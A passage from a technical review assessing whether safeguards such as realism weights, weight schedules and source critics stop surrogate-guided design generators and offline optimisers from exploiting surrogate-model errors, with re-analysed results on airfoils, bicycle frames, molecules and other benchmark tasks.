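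*IR³* (2026) proposes an "automatic thermostat" for language models, a penalty that grows when estimated reward exploitation exceeds a set limit and relaxes when exploitation is under control. For a design generator, the gap between predicted and simulated quality could serve as that estimate.

Such a rule can create its own cycle. Lowering γ₁ lets the discriminator pull designs back towards the data, the gap closes, and the rule raises γ₁ until exploitation starts again. Lowering the limit on γ₁ after each breach would damp the cycle. Saving the checkpoint with the best simulated quality would limit the damage. This also works with Chen and Ahmed's original schedule if the checks continue into the last part of training, where the weight rises fastest.

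## Did the fixes work in the design studies that used them?

PaDGAN, MO-PaDGAN and PcDGAN all used both fixes when generating airfoils, and all three outperformed the models they were compared with in their papers. Surrogate-guided training can therefore succeed with the fixes, but it is unknown whether it would have failed without them, because none of the three papers trains the same model with and without a fix. The closest evidence is a 2022 experiment on bicycle frames, which multiplied quality by the output of a different classifier and got mostly better designs.

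| Model | Designs | Fixes described | Compared with | Source of the reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaDGAN | Airfoils | Both | Plain GAN | XFOIL |
| MO-PaDGAN | Airfoils | Both | Plain GAN and two conventional methods | XFOIL |
| PcDGAN | Airfoils | Both | CcGAN | The surrogate used in training |
| PaDGAN with a feasibility classifier | Bicycle frames | Neither | The same model without the classifier | Structural simulation |

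The three airfoil papers contain ten test problems in total, seven of them synthetic. In those seven, the generator used the exact formula for performance, so there was no surrogate error for a fix to correct. The other three problems all use the same 38,802 airfoils.

### PaDGAN against a plain GAN

Chen and Ahmed trained PaDGAN and a plain GAN ten times each and scored the generated airfoils with XFOIL. The average lift-to-drag ratio was 76.07 for PaDGAN and 56.17 for the plain GAN, a gain of 35%. The paper's headline figure, a 28% average gain, also includes three synthetic problems.

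The standard deviations are large, at 43.98 for PaDGAN and 66.45 for the plain GAN. If they describe the spread between individual airfoils, the difference of 19.9 between the models is unlikely to be due to chance. With 1,000 airfoils per model, for example, it would be about eight times its standard error. If they describe the spread between the ten trainings, the difference would be smaller than its standard error of about 25. The first reading is more plausible because lift-to-drag ratios vary widely between airfoils, even in the dataset.

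Because the airfoils were scored with XFOIL, this is a useful check on the surrogate. If the generator had settled on airfoils that the surrogate badly overrates, it would have scored poorly, as plain gradient ascent did on the Branin function. PaDGAN avoided this, but its airfoils could still have beaten the plain GAN's while performing moderately worse than the surrogate predicted.

The comparison with a plain GAN doesn't show how much the fixes contributed to PaDGAN's score. A plain GAN has no quality loss, so it uses no surrogate and the fixes don't apply to it. The gain of 19.9 combines the effects of rewarding quality, rewarding variety and applying both fixes. Without the fixes, PaDGAN might still have scored 76, or it might have scored below the plain GAN.

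### MO-PaDGAN and the search for the best airfoils

MO-PaDGAN is trained to generate airfoils with both a high lift coefficient and a high lift-to-drag ratio. Chen and Ahmed tested the trained generator by searching over five of its input numbers for the best airfoils, and they scored every candidate with XFOIL. They ran the same search with a plain GAN and with two conventional ways of describing an airfoil, singular value decomposition (SVD) and free-form deformation (FFD). SVD builds each shape from five typical variations found in the dataset, and FFD moves 12 control points around a starting shape.

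They compared the results by *hypervolume*, which is an area when there are two performance measures. Each design is a point on a plot with lift on one axis and lift-to-drag ratio on the other, and each point forms a rectangle with the origin. The hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover together. It grows when the search finds a design that is better on one measure without being worse on the other, or a new compromise between the two.

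MO-PaDGAN's final hypervolume was on average over 180% higher than that of the second-best method. That sounds like a near-tripling of performance, but hypervolume multiplies two gains together. The lift and drag figures that Chen and Ahmed list for the best airfoils from ten evolutionary searches make this clear:

| Method | Highest lift coefficient | Highest lift-to-drag ratio | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
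| MO-PaDGAN | 1.71 | 288 | 488 |
| Plain GAN | 1.08 | 190 | 205 |
| SVD | 1.33 | 142 | 184 |
| FFD | 0.93 | 181 | 163 |

The areas here are calculated in the original units from all ten searches combined, so they differ from the averages in the paper. MO-PaDGAN's best lift is 58% higher than the plain GAN's and its best ratio is 51% higher, which together make its area 138% larger.

A gain of 50% or more is still large, and it suggests that the surrogate's guidance helped. The surrogate guided the generator during training, but XFOIL calculated the final scores, so surrogate error alone does not explain the improvement. XFOIL error could partly explain it, since the search would also tend to favour shapes that XFOIL overrates.

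The experiment is a weak test of the fixes because each search tried 165 airfoils and kept the best. If surrogate errors had spoiled half of what the generator could produce, the search could have discarded that half and still achieved a high hypervolume. The result therefore describes the best airfoils the generator can produce, while the fixes are meant to protect its training as a whole.

The ten runs are also repetitions of the search, and the paper does not report ten separate trainings of the generator, even though Chen and Ahmed hoped to improve stability from one training to the next. They do mention seeing no qualitative difference in results despite the randomness of training, but only for the synthetic problems, where the exact formula replaced the surrogate.

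An earlier workshop paper on MO-PaDGAN by Chen and Ahmed raises the possibility that the fixes were unnecessary. It uses the same airfoils, the same kind of surrogate and the same loss weights (γ₀ = 5 and γ₁ = 0.2), but mentions neither fix. Among randomly sampled airfoils, the highest lift-to-drag ratio was 238 for MO-PaDGAN, 181 for the dataset and 131 for a plain GAN. If Chen and Ahmed did not use the fixes here, a surrogate-guided generator could do well on airfoils without them. But the paper is short, so they may have used the fixes without describing them.

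### PcDGAN and the surrogate as judge

PcDGAN generates airfoils with a requested lift-to-drag ratio, scaled between 0 and 1. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues compared it with CcGAN, an earlier GAN that also accepts a numerical request. They trained each model ten times and tested it on 100 requests between 0.05 and 0.95, generating 1,000 designs per request.

| Problem | Label error, CcGAN | Label error, PcDGAN | Likelihood, CcGAN | Likelihood, PcDGAN |
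|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, even data | 0.130 | 0.073 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Synthetic, uneven data | 0.082 | 0.068 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Airfoils | 0.119 | 0.028 | 3.4 | 11.2 |

*Label error* is the average gap between the requested and the estimated performance. For scale, a generator that ignored the request and always produced airfoils at the dataset's average of 0.45 would have an error of about 0.23. *Likelihood* is the probability density of the designs' performance at the requested value, so it is high when many designs land close to the request. On airfoils, it rose from 3.429 with CcGAN to 11.181 with PcDGAN. The paper reports this as a 69% improvement, dividing the increase by PcDGAN's score. Relative to CcGAN's score, the increase is 226%.

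The likelihood score and the average error are less independent than they look, so the likelihood score adds little to the case for PcDGAN on airfoils. A bell curve centred on the request with a standard deviation of 0.036 would have a density of about 11.2 at that point and an average error of about 0.028, almost exactly PcDGAN's figures.

PcDGAN differs from CcGAN in much more than the two fixes. It adds the DPP loss, with a quality term that scores how well a design meets the request. Each training step uses designs near a single requested value, chosen so that rare values come up as often as common ones. The request also enters the networks through different layers. PcDGAN's discriminator trains on real and generated airfoils in separate steps, while CcGAN did not work at all until Heyrani Nobari and colleagues mixed them. Because one such detail can decide whether a GAN trains, the comparison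 cannot isolate the effect of the realism weight or the schedule.

The larger problem is the source of the airfoil figures. The network that estimated performance for the evaluation was the same surrogate that had guided PcDGAN's training. If e(x) is again the surrogate's error and c is the request, the true gap is

$$|q(x)-c|=|q'(x)-c-e(x)|$$

Training pushes q′(x) towards c, and the evaluation measures how close q′(x) came to c. If the generator satisfied the surrogate perfectly, the reported error would be zero for every airfoil, while the true error would equal the size of e(x). The evaluation therefore cannot detect a surrogate error that misdirects training. This can hide a gap like the one in *Range-GAN*, whose aeroplanes met far fewer requests when measured than its estimator predicted.

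The test also favours PcDGAN over CcGAN. CcGAN's loss contains no surrogate prediction, so training does not push its generator towards airfoils whose surrogate errors make the reported gap smaller. Surrogate errors will often widen the gap reported for CcGAN's airfoils, but they tend not to show up in the gap reported for PcDGAN's.

Surrogate error seems unlikely to reverse the result, although PcDGAN's true advantage could easily be smaller than the reported one. PcDGAN's true average error can be at most the reported 0.028 plus the surrogate's average error on its airfoils. If CcGAN's reported 0.119 is correct, the surrogate would have to be off by at least 0.091 on average on PcDGAN's airfoils to erase the advantage. That is about 60% of the standard deviation of performance in the dataset.

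The surrogate is least trustworthy for extreme requests. Only 0.18% of the dataset, about 70 airfoils, has a scaled ratio above 0.9, and only 0.5% has one below 0.1. If the 100 requests were evenly spaced, about a ninth fell in these two ranges. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues trained the surrogate on balanced batches so that rare values would not be underweighted. This makes the network fit those 70 airfoils more closely, but it adds no information about other airfoils with the same performance.

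They did consider this problem. Their code runs XFOIL on generated airfoils, and they write that the trends between the models carry over to simulation. This supports the ranking, but the paper gives no simulated figures to show the size of the gap. At the XFOIL speed that Sharpe and Hansman measured, simulating 1,000 airfoils for each of 100 requests would take only 42 minutes per trained model.

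PcDGAN cut the label error by 44% and 17% on the synthetic problems, where the error was calculated with the exact formula. It cut the error by 76% on airfoils, where the error was estimated with the surrogate. The problems differ in too many ways to attribute the larger figure to the surrogate, but a surrogate that understated PcDGAN's label error would produce the same pattern.

PcDGAN with both fixes seems to train reliably on airfoils. Its label error there had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with 0.026 for CcGAN, and Heyrani Nobari and colleagues report little variation between trainings. A generator that had collapsed would probably have missed the requested labels, even by the surrogate's estimate.

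### A classifier in place of the discriminator

*Design Target Achievement Index* tested the idea of multiplying quality by a probability more directly. The designs were 4,500 bicycle frames, each with 37 parameters and ten performance measures. Some combinations of parameters are infeasible because a tube has negative thickness, for example, or the parts do not meet. The study trained a classifier in advance to estimate the probability Q(x) that a frame is feasible, and then used

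$$q(x)=Q(x)\,q'(x)$$

as the quality in the DPP loss. This is the realism weight's formula with Q in place of D, so it likewise adds a separate term to the loss, here one that favours feasible frames. With the study's settings of γ₀ = 5 and γ₁ = 0.5, that term has a weight of 5.

The surrogate accounted for only 68% of the variance in performance across the dataset, so judging the generated frames with it would have been risky. The study instead generated 250 frames from each trained model, removed the infeasible ones and ran a structural simulation on the rest. It trained each version three times and reported the median.

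The experiment covers two ways of combining ten performance measures into one quality score. The *target score* rewards a frame for reaching set targets. Only a quarter of the frames in the dataset meet each target. *Random weighting*, MO-PaDGAN's method, averages the measures with weights that change at random.

| Measure | Target score, no classifier | Target score, classifier | Random weighting, no classifier | Random weighting, classifier |
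|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible frames | 83.2% | 95.9% | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| Targets met | 51.4% | 69.8% | 48.4% | 67.7% |
| Hypervolume (×10⁻⁷) | 3.40 | 3.82 | 2.95 | 3.82 |
| Variety of designs | 5.80 | 9.48 | 7.11 | 6.21 |

The classifier raised the share of targets met by 18 to 19 percentage points in both cases, and hypervolume also rose. Its effect on feasibility was inconsistent, even though that is the property it estimates. Feasibility rose 12.7 points with the target score but fell 4.6 points with random weighting. The fall may be due to chance, because with 250 frames a rate near 85% has a standard error of about 2.3 points from sampling alone, and the study also reports moderate variation between trainings.

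Since the simulation scored only feasible frames, removing infeasible ones does not explain the rise in targets met. One possible explanation, close to Chen and Ahmed's argument for the realism weight, is that pushing the generator towards feasible frames also pushes it towards the surrogate's training data, where the surrogate's slopes are more reliable. Infeasible frames are missing from that data because they have no simulated performance to learn from. Another possible explanation is that the added term reduced the surrogate's share of the total gradient. In that case, a smaller γ₁ might have worked as well, but the study did not test one.

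The result also may not hold for the discriminator. The classifier was trained on labelled examples of feasible and infeasible frames and then kept fixed, whereas a discriminator's output changes as the generator changes.

### What the bicycle frames suggest about training without the fixes

The same study is one of the few to test MO-PaDGAN on a problem other than airfoils. Training was unstable until the scores were bounded. The study's explanation is that MO-PaDGAN needs the scores within a batch to be similar in magnitude.

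A likely reason is the same rounding problem that very small values of D can cause in the DPP matrix. With γ₀ = 5, a tenfold difference in quality between two frames makes their diagonal entries differ by a factor of 10¹⁰. Bounding the surrogate's scores does not limit the differences that the realism weight adds, so a fix meant to stabilise training could destabilise it if the code does not handle rounding carefully.

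Once the scores were bounded, MO-PaDGAN trained on the frames well enough to be compared with a plain GAN. The study mentions neither of Chen and Ahmed's fixes. A companion paper, *Towards Goal, Feasibility, and Diversity-Oriented Deep Generative Models in Design* (2022), also compares the two models, but its figures match the first study's, so it is not an independent replication.

| Measure | Plain GAN | MO-PaDGAN |
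|---|---|---|
| Feasible frames | 65.2% | 87.1% |
| Targets met | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| Average target score | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Hypervolume (×10⁻⁷) | 3.04 | 2.95 |

MO-PaDGAN produced far more feasible frames and met more targets, but it did slightly worse on the two overall measures of performance than a GAN with no performance information. An inaccurate surrogate or variation between training runs could explain this. If the study did leave out both fixes, training did not fail without them, but the benefit may have been smaller.

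A much simpler safeguard, limiting the range of each parameter, also did well on the frames. In the study, NSGA-II, the evolutionary search method, ran on the same surrogate with every parameter kept between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the dataset. Without these limits, according to the study, the search would have exploited the surrogate's errors too easily and could also have scored well just by shrinking the frame. NSGA-II met 76.0% of the targets, against 69.8% for the best GAN. Such limits suit frames with 37 meaningful parameters, but they would do less for an airfoil described by 384 coordinates, because every coordinate can be within its usual range while the outline is jagged.

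### The missing comparison

Later work has used these models without isolating the effects of the fixes. Regenwetter and colleagues, for example, included MO-PaDGAN among three GANs that they trained to demonstrate their evaluation measures. The three GANs have losses that reward different things, so differences in their results cannot be attributed to the realism weight or the schedule.

A proper test would train PaDGAN on airfoils with neither fix, with the realism weight alone, with the schedule alone, and with both. Two controls would separate the effect of each fix from that of a weaker quality loss. One would use a smaller constant γ₁ and no realism weight, and the other would hold γ₁ constant at the schedule's average.

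XFOIL would have to score the resulting airfoils, and the surrogate's predictions for the same airfoils should appear beside those scores. Comparing the two would show whether a fix reduces exploitation of the surrogate or only improves the shapes. Simulation would be the quick part, since training each of six versions ten times and generating 1,000 airfoils per training would require 60,000 XFOIL runs, or about 25 minutes.

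Alongside the simulators in *EngiBench*, Felten and colleagues provide short, single-file implementations of several generators, including a plain GAN and one with a Bézier output layer. A researcher who added the quality loss and the two fixes could run the same code on problems other than airfoils. Testing other problems matters because the published results with both fixes come from a single dataset.

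Ten trainings per version would be enough to compare average quality, but they would show a difference in how often training collapses only if that difference were large. Suppose three of 20 trainings collapsed, all of them in the version without a fix. Chance alone would put all three in the same group of ten about 21% of the time. With five collapses, the figure drops to about 3%. If the fixes prevent a failure that happens in only one training in ten, detecting the improvement would take well over a hundred trainings.

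## Do source critics keep optimisation where the surrogate is reliable?

No test compares PaDGAN with and without its safeguard, but such tests exist for a similar one, *adaptive source critic regularisation*. This method, which Yao and colleagues developed for offline optimisation, lowers a design's score when a network called the *source critic* rates the design as unlike the reference data. In tests on eight tasks, it usually improved the design that Bayesian optimisation ranked first. Results were mixed for gradient ascent, which is closer to how a generator learns. Much of the benefit seems to come from ranking designs better after the search has found them. There is less evidence that the critic keeps the search where the surrogate is accurate.

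### The constraint and the critic

Plain offline optimisation looks for the design x with the highest predicted quality q′(x). Yao and colleagues add a condition:

$$\max_x\; q'(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim data}[c(x')]$$

Here c is the critic, so a design must score at least as well with it as the average reference design. For molecules, proteins and DNA, x is a compressed code that a separate network turns back into a design. The condition is strict, because half of the real reference designs fail it if their critic scores are spread symmetrically around the average.

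The critic comes from the Wasserstein GAN, a variant of the GAN without probabilities. Its training makes the following difference as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim data}[c(x')]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim search}[c(x)]$$

The critic learns to give high scores to reference designs and low scores to the designs the search proposes. Its slope may not exceed a limit K, because otherwise the difference between the two groups' average scores could grow without bound. The largest possible difference, divided by K, is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the proposed designs would have to move to match the reference data. Yao and colleagues enforce the limit by clamping all the critic's weights between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update.

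Enforcing the condition exactly is impractical, so they turn it into a penalty. The search minimises the Lagrangian

$$\mathcal{L}(x;\lambda)=-q'(x)+\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim data}[c(x')]-c(x)\right)$$

At λ = 0 this is plain optimisation of the surrogate, and at very large λ the surrogate hardly matters.

Suppose the average reference design has a critic score of 2.0. Design A has a predicted quality of 0.9 and a critic score of 0.5, while design B has 0.7 and 2.1. At λ = 0.25, A's total is 0.9 − 0.375 = 0.525 and B's is 0.7 + 0.025 = 0.725, so B ranks higher. At λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.75 and 0.71, so A ranks higher even though it fails the original condition. How strictly the penalty enforces that condition therefore depends on λ. The penalty also gives B a small bonus for being more typical than the average reference design.

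### How the method chooses λ

Yao and colleagues write λ as α/(1 − α), so that α runs from 0 (surrogate only) to 1 (critic only). Before scoring each batch of designs, the method sets α as follows.

1. Draw random candidates from a standard normal distribution, which is roughly how the codes are distributed.
2. For each of 200 evenly spaced values of α, find the candidate at which the two slopes come closest to cancelling, meaning that (1 − α)∇q′ + α∇c is smallest.
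3. Discard the value of α if even this candidate leaves a combined slope above a set threshold.
4. For each remaining α, compute −(1 − α)q′ + α(E[c(data)] − c) at its candidate, and keep the α that gives the highest result.

The second step looks for a point where the Lagrangian is nearly flat instead of solving the hard problem of finding its minimum. The Lagrangian is flat at its minimum, so a nearly flat point is a guess at the minimum that takes little compute. The fourth step follows from duality, a standard way of handling constraints, which chooses the λ that makes the Lagrangian's minimum as high as possible.

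Both steps are approximations, so the method is better judged by its results than by the theory behind it. A flat point can also be a maximum or a saddle point, and the quantity in step 4 is the Lagrangian multiplied by 1 − α, which changes the answer. For a candidate with exactly the average critic score, step 4 favours the largest α if the predicted quality is 0.5, but α = 0 if it is −0.5. Adding a constant to every prediction can therefore change the strength of the penalty, although it doesn't change which design is best.

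### An added penalty compared with a multiplied weight

The penalty moves a design in the direction ∇q′ + λ∇c. The surrogate's gradient keeps its full strength on every design, however unrealistic, so the critic can keep a design near the data only by outweighing that gradient with an opposing one. The critic's term has size at most λK, so a false surrogate slope steeper than that still moves the design away from the data. With a linear quality loss, PaDGAN's realism weight instead shrinks the surrogate's gradient where D is low.

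With the DPP loss, however, the realism weight is an added penalty. The sum log q′ + log D has the same form as the Lagrangian, with log q′ as the predicted quality, log D as the critic and λ fixed at 1. The critic experiments are therefore closer to Chen and Ahmed's method than they seem when it is written as the product Dq′. Replacing Dq′ with D^λq′ would make the penalty's strength adjustable.

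The GAN term adds to this λ. In PcDGAN, the weights at the end of training are 3.4 on log D and 2.4 on log q′, so λ is effectively 1.4. PcDGAN's schedule increases the quality weight during training, so λ falls. Halfway through, with p = 5, the quality weight is 1/32 of its final value and λ is about 14.

The two forms also differ when scores are negative, as they all are on the Branin test function. Multiplying a score of −13 by D = 0.01 gives −0.13, which would rank an unrealistic design above a realistic one with the same score. PaDGAN avoids this by scaling quality to between 0 and 1, while an added penalty works on any scale.

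A discriminator's probability flattens out near zero, but the critic's score has no lower bound, so it can keep a useful slope on designs far from the data.

### The eight-task test

Yao and colleagues combined the critic with gradient ascent and with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the designs scored so far to choose the next batch. They let each search score 2,048 designs, then evaluated either its first choice or its top 128 with the true function. The table gives the average true score of the first choice over ten runs, and higher is better.

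| Task | Best in dataset | Bayesian, no critic | Bayesian, critic | Gradient, no critic | Gradient, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin function | −13.0 | −11.0 | −2.6 | −245.1 | −2.9 |
| Molecule, penalised logP | 11.3 | −52.5 | 21.3 | −5.37 | −68.6 |
| DNA binding | 0.439 | 0.586 | 0.570 | 0.429 | 0.571 |
| Protein fluorescence | 3.53 | 1.43 | 3.60 | 3.18 | 3.74 |
| Gene expression | 7.12 | 5.65 | 7.51 | 6.82 | 5.89 |
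| Molecule, blood response | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 | −1.95 | −1.95 |
| Robot shape | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Warfarin dose | −0.19 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Average rank of 16 methods | | 8.8 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 7.4 |

With Bayesian optimisation, the critic improved the first choice on seven tasks, and the average rank of 3.8 was the best of any method (the next best was 5.5). The first choice beat the whole dataset on six tasks, up from three. The gains on Branin, fluorescence and gene expression are more than three standard errors. On DNA binding, blood response and warfarin, the differences are well within the noise.

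With gradient ascent, the critic helped on four tasks, hurt on three and made no difference on one. It fixed the extreme failure on Branin, but on logP the score of the first-choice design fell from −5.37 to −68.6. That drop is a little under two standard errors, because the spread between runs rose from 1.44 to 109.8. The lower average may be partly bad luck, but the critic made results on this task much less predictable.

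For fluorescence, gene expression and blood response, the "true" function is another learned model, trained on a larger dataset that was unavailable to the searches. On these tasks, a poor design would score well if the surrogate and this model both overrated it. The Branin and DNA-binding scores are exact, and a physics simulation scores the robot.

### Better searching or better ranking?

When each method could submit 128 designs, most of the critic's advantage with Bayesian optimisation disappeared. The best of the 128 scored 135.3 on logP without the critic and 122.1 with it. On six other tasks the two versions were close, and only fluorescence showed a large gain, from 2.26 to 3.74. The version with the critic still had a better average rank, 3.0 against 6.6, but a tiny difference in score can improve a rank a lot.

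Without the critic, the search's first choice in the logP task averaged −52.5, yet its top 128 included a molecule scoring 135.3. The search had found excellent molecules but ranked a bad one first. Yao and colleagues compared the true scores of all 2,048 molecules from each search and found similar distributions with and without the critic. They conclude that the critic makes the ranking more accurate. Distance covariance, which measures how strongly the search's scores depend on the true scores, rose from 0.392 to 0.535 when the score included the critic's penalty.

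On this task, the critic did little to keep the search away from bad designs, but it helped to recognise them afterwards. In one example, the first choice with the critic was a long chain of carbon atoms without rings, scoring 22.1, whereas the plain search had chosen the two-ringed molecule described earlier.

The improved ranking does not prove that the surrogate was more accurate on the chosen designs, because the penalty can itself help identify high-scoring designs. If typical molecules tend to have higher logP scores than the strange ones a search produces, penalising strangeness improves the ranking even if the surrogate is equally wrong about both. A more direct test would compare the surrogate's error on the first choices with and without the critic.

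The improvement is also smaller for lower-ranked designs. With Bayesian optimisation and the critic, the first choice averaged 21.3 on logP, but the design at the 90th percentile averaged −12.2. Across the eight tasks, the critic version's average rank at this percentile was 7.9, against 9.6 without the critic. Simulated annealing, an older search method, did better still, averaging 6.0 with no critic.

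This limits what the results imply for a generator, which has to produce good designs in general and not just one good first choice. The results do support using the critic after training to rank many generated designs by predicted quality minus the penalty, and then simulating the top-ranked ones.

### Fixed and adaptive penalties

To test whether the adaptive choice of α matters, Yao and colleagues repeated Bayesian optimisation with α fixed at five values. These are the average first-choice scores:

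| α | λ | Branin | logP | DNA binding | Fluorescence | Gene expression | Blood response | Robot | Warfarin | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −11.0 | −52.5 | 0.586 | 1.43 | 5.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −9.8 | −4.39 | 0.535 | 1.43 | 4.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −7.9 | −83.9 | 0.601 | 1.43 | 5.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 3.6 |
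| 0.8 | 4 | −5.2 | −43.3 | 0.654 | 1.66 | 6.49 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 2.4 |
| 1 | infinite | −99.5 | −46.8 | 0.454 | 3.74 | 5.26 | 0.52 | 0.62 | −9.04 | 4.8 |
| Adaptive | varies | −2.6 | 21.3 | 0.570 | 3.60 | 7.51 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 1.9 |

No fixed value of α was best on every task. Using the critic alone worked best on protein fluorescence but worst on Branin and warfarin. Yao and colleagues explain that predicted quality and the critic's score can differ greatly in size from task to task, so the same α can be too weak on one and too strong on another.

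The adaptive method's advantage over a well-chosen constant is smaller than its advantage over no critic. A fixed α of 0.8 had an average rank of 2.4, against 1.9 for the adaptive method, and beat the adaptive method on DNA binding and blood response. The test included no values of λ between 4 and infinity. Fluorescence scored 1.66 at λ = 4 and 3.74 at infinity, so a fixed λ of 20 or 100 might have worked well there.

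The row for α = 1 shows that realistic designs don't necessarily perform well. Here the search uses only the critic, which rewards typical designs regardless of performance, and its average rank was the worst of the six.

For gradient ascent, adapting α barely changed the average rank, which was 2.3 with the adaptive α, 2.4 with α fixed at 0.5, and 3.6 without the critic. On logP, all four fixed penalties gave a worse first choice than no penalty, so the adaptive rule did not cause the poor result there.

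Fixed penalties seem to avoid the surrogate's errors partly by keeping the search at its starting point, which also stops it from finding anything new. Gradient ascent with the critic starts from the best designs in the dataset. On DNA binding, its first choice scored exactly 0.439, the best score in the dataset, at every fixed α above zero. With α between 0.2 and 0.8, even the best of its 128 submissions scored 0.439. With 128 submissions, plain gradient ascent reached 0.977 and the adaptive version reached 0.722.

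*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* notes that the dataset may cover the best region poorly. A critic that always kept the search within the data would then rule out the best designs. The adaptive version was less strict on Branin, where its first choices with Bayesian optimisation averaged −2.6. That is well above the dataset's best of −13.0 and not far from the function's maximum of about −0.4.

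### Does the critic need retraining?

Yao and colleagues retrain the critic after every four batches, on the newest designs. When they trained it only once, the first choice from Bayesian optimisation got worse on five tasks and better on three. On logP, its score fell from 21.3 to −55.6. With 128 submissions, retraining made hardly any difference.

Gradient ascent did not consistently benefit from retraining the critic. Yao and colleagues attribute this to its designs staying in the same part of the design space, so a retrained critic learns little new. A GAN's generator also changes gradually, but it can move a long way over thousands of steps, and PaDGAN's discriminator trains at every step.

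The critic learns from the search's own designs, so its scores may be unreliable in regions the search has not reached. *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) argues more generally that many methods identify unfamiliar designs using features of one particular surrogate or search, which does not guarantee that they cover all the regions where the surrogate fails.

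The extra computation is modest on harder problems. On logP, training the critic and choosing α added 29% to the running time of Bayesian optimisation and 7% to that of gradient ascent. On Branin, where a run takes only seconds or minutes, they added 257% to Bayesian optimisation and 680% to gradient ascent.

### Adding a reward for variety

A critic judges one design at a time, so it cannot tell whether a search has proposed the same design 100 times. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025), in *Diversity By Design*, keep the critic constraint and add a term for variety. If p_s is the distribution of the search's designs, their objective is

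$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_s}[q'(x)]-\frac{\beta}{\tau}\,D_{KL}\left(p_s\,\|\,p^{\tau}\right)$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p^τ, the data with each design weighted by e^(τq), where q is its known quality. The search therefore has to match the spread of the data, with more emphasis on the better designs. This is called distribution matching. They set β and τ to 1 throughout. They also replace the grid of α values with a formula that is only a lower bound on the quantity they want to maximise. A simple search over λ is certain to find the maximum of this bound.

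The study then removes each part in turn. The table shows how much higher the best of 128 designs scored than the best design in the dataset, averaged over six tasks and with scores multiplied by 100.

| Search method | Neither | Critic only | Matching only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 6.8 | 10.5 | about 0 | 14.2 |
| Adam | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 14.5 |
| CoSyNE (evolutionary) | −0.6 | 5.0 | −0.7 | 12.3 |
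| CMA-ES (evolutionary) | 14.4 | 16.7 | 15.8 | 17.5 |
| Bayesian, expected improvement | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.7 |
| Bayesian, upper confidence bound | 19.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.5 |

Removing the critic from the full method eliminated nearly all of the gain for gradient ascent, Adam and CoSyNE, and reduced it by about half a point for the two Bayesian methods. Comparing "both" with "matching only" is the cleaner of the two ways to measure the critic's effect, because the code is the same except that "matching only" sets λ to zero. The critic-only version uses the earlier algorithm for choosing α, so it differs from the full method in more than one respect.

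Adam adjusts the designs directly here, rather than a generator's parameters as in PaDGAN, but the large effect on the two gradient methods is still relevant to generators.

With gradient ascent, the median of the 128 designs exceeded the dataset's median by 10.5 points without the critic or distribution matching, 21.2 with the critic alone and 9.5 with both. Distribution matching seems to have cancelled the critic's benefit by spreading the designs out. Yao, Gee and Bastani acknowledge the weak medians and argue that the best design matters most in offline optimisation. The critic-only result is more encouraging for a generator that has to produce good designs consistently.

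The critic alone did not increase variety. With Adam, the average distance between designs was about 52 points below the dataset's, with or without the critic. With Bayesian optimisation using expected improvement, it was 47.1 points above the dataset's without the critic and 30.0 points above with it. Adding the matching term raised this to 74.2 points. PaDGAN also uses a separate part of its loss for variety, so in both methods the realism term only has to keep designs realistic.

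### Distance terms in molecule and image generators

Some newer generators replace the learned critic with a direct measure of distance. Lawrence, Vani and colleagues (2026), in *PairIT*, trained a network to modify a starting molecule so that it gains a desired property. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator to raise a reward, and a learned model of the property supplied that reward. For a new molecule g made from a starting molecule s, the main part of the reward is

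$$p(g)-p(s)+2\cdot\mathbf{1}[p(g)>0.5]+w\,\mathrm{Tan}(g,s)$$

Here p is the predicted probability that a molecule has the property, and the second term adds a bonus of 2 if p crosses 0.5. Tan is the Tanimoto similarity, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many structural features two molecules share. This last term is partly meant to keep the molecules where the property model is reliable.

With w = 0, the generator collapsed onto molecules that the property model wrongly scored highly and that barely resembled the starting ones. The share of molecules that were valid, new and improved fell to 0% for crossing the blood–brain barrier and 22% for activity against HIV. At w = 5, similarity recovered and predicted activity stayed high. A hard rule that penalised any molecule with a similarity below 0.2 worked about as well, though activity was slightly lower.

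This is strong evidence that a generator can exploit a learned reward and that a distance term can stop it. Lawrence and colleagues score their final molecules with a second property model, so the 0% suggests that the exploits worked only on the first model. But both models learned from the same small datasets, and laboratory measurements could give different results. The distance term also has a large weight. At w = 5, raising the similarity from 0.3 to 0.7 adds 2 points, as much as the bonus for making a molecule active.

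Training also included a Kullback–Leibler penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for moving away from the original generator, but this did not prevent the collapse. Lawrence and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps a molecule's text encoding probable under the original generator, which doesn't keep the molecule chemically close to its starting point. A stronger penalty might have worked better, but the explanation is also relevant to design generators, which can stay close to an earlier network while producing designs unlike the surrogate's training data.

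Such a penalty has drawbacks in image generators. *GARDO* (2025) describes a generator that learned to score well on the legibility of text in its images while image quality declined. A constant penalty for departing from a reference model reduces this kind of exploitation, but it also confines the generator to a safe region and blocks solutions that the reference model lacks. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) likewise reports that a Kullback–Leibler penalty slows the growth of the reward. It instead proposes training on several rewards at once, so that a shortcut that raises one is more likely to lower another. The fixed values of α that left gradient ascent at its starting designs had a similar effect to these penalties.

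### Refusing to trust predictions where data are sparse

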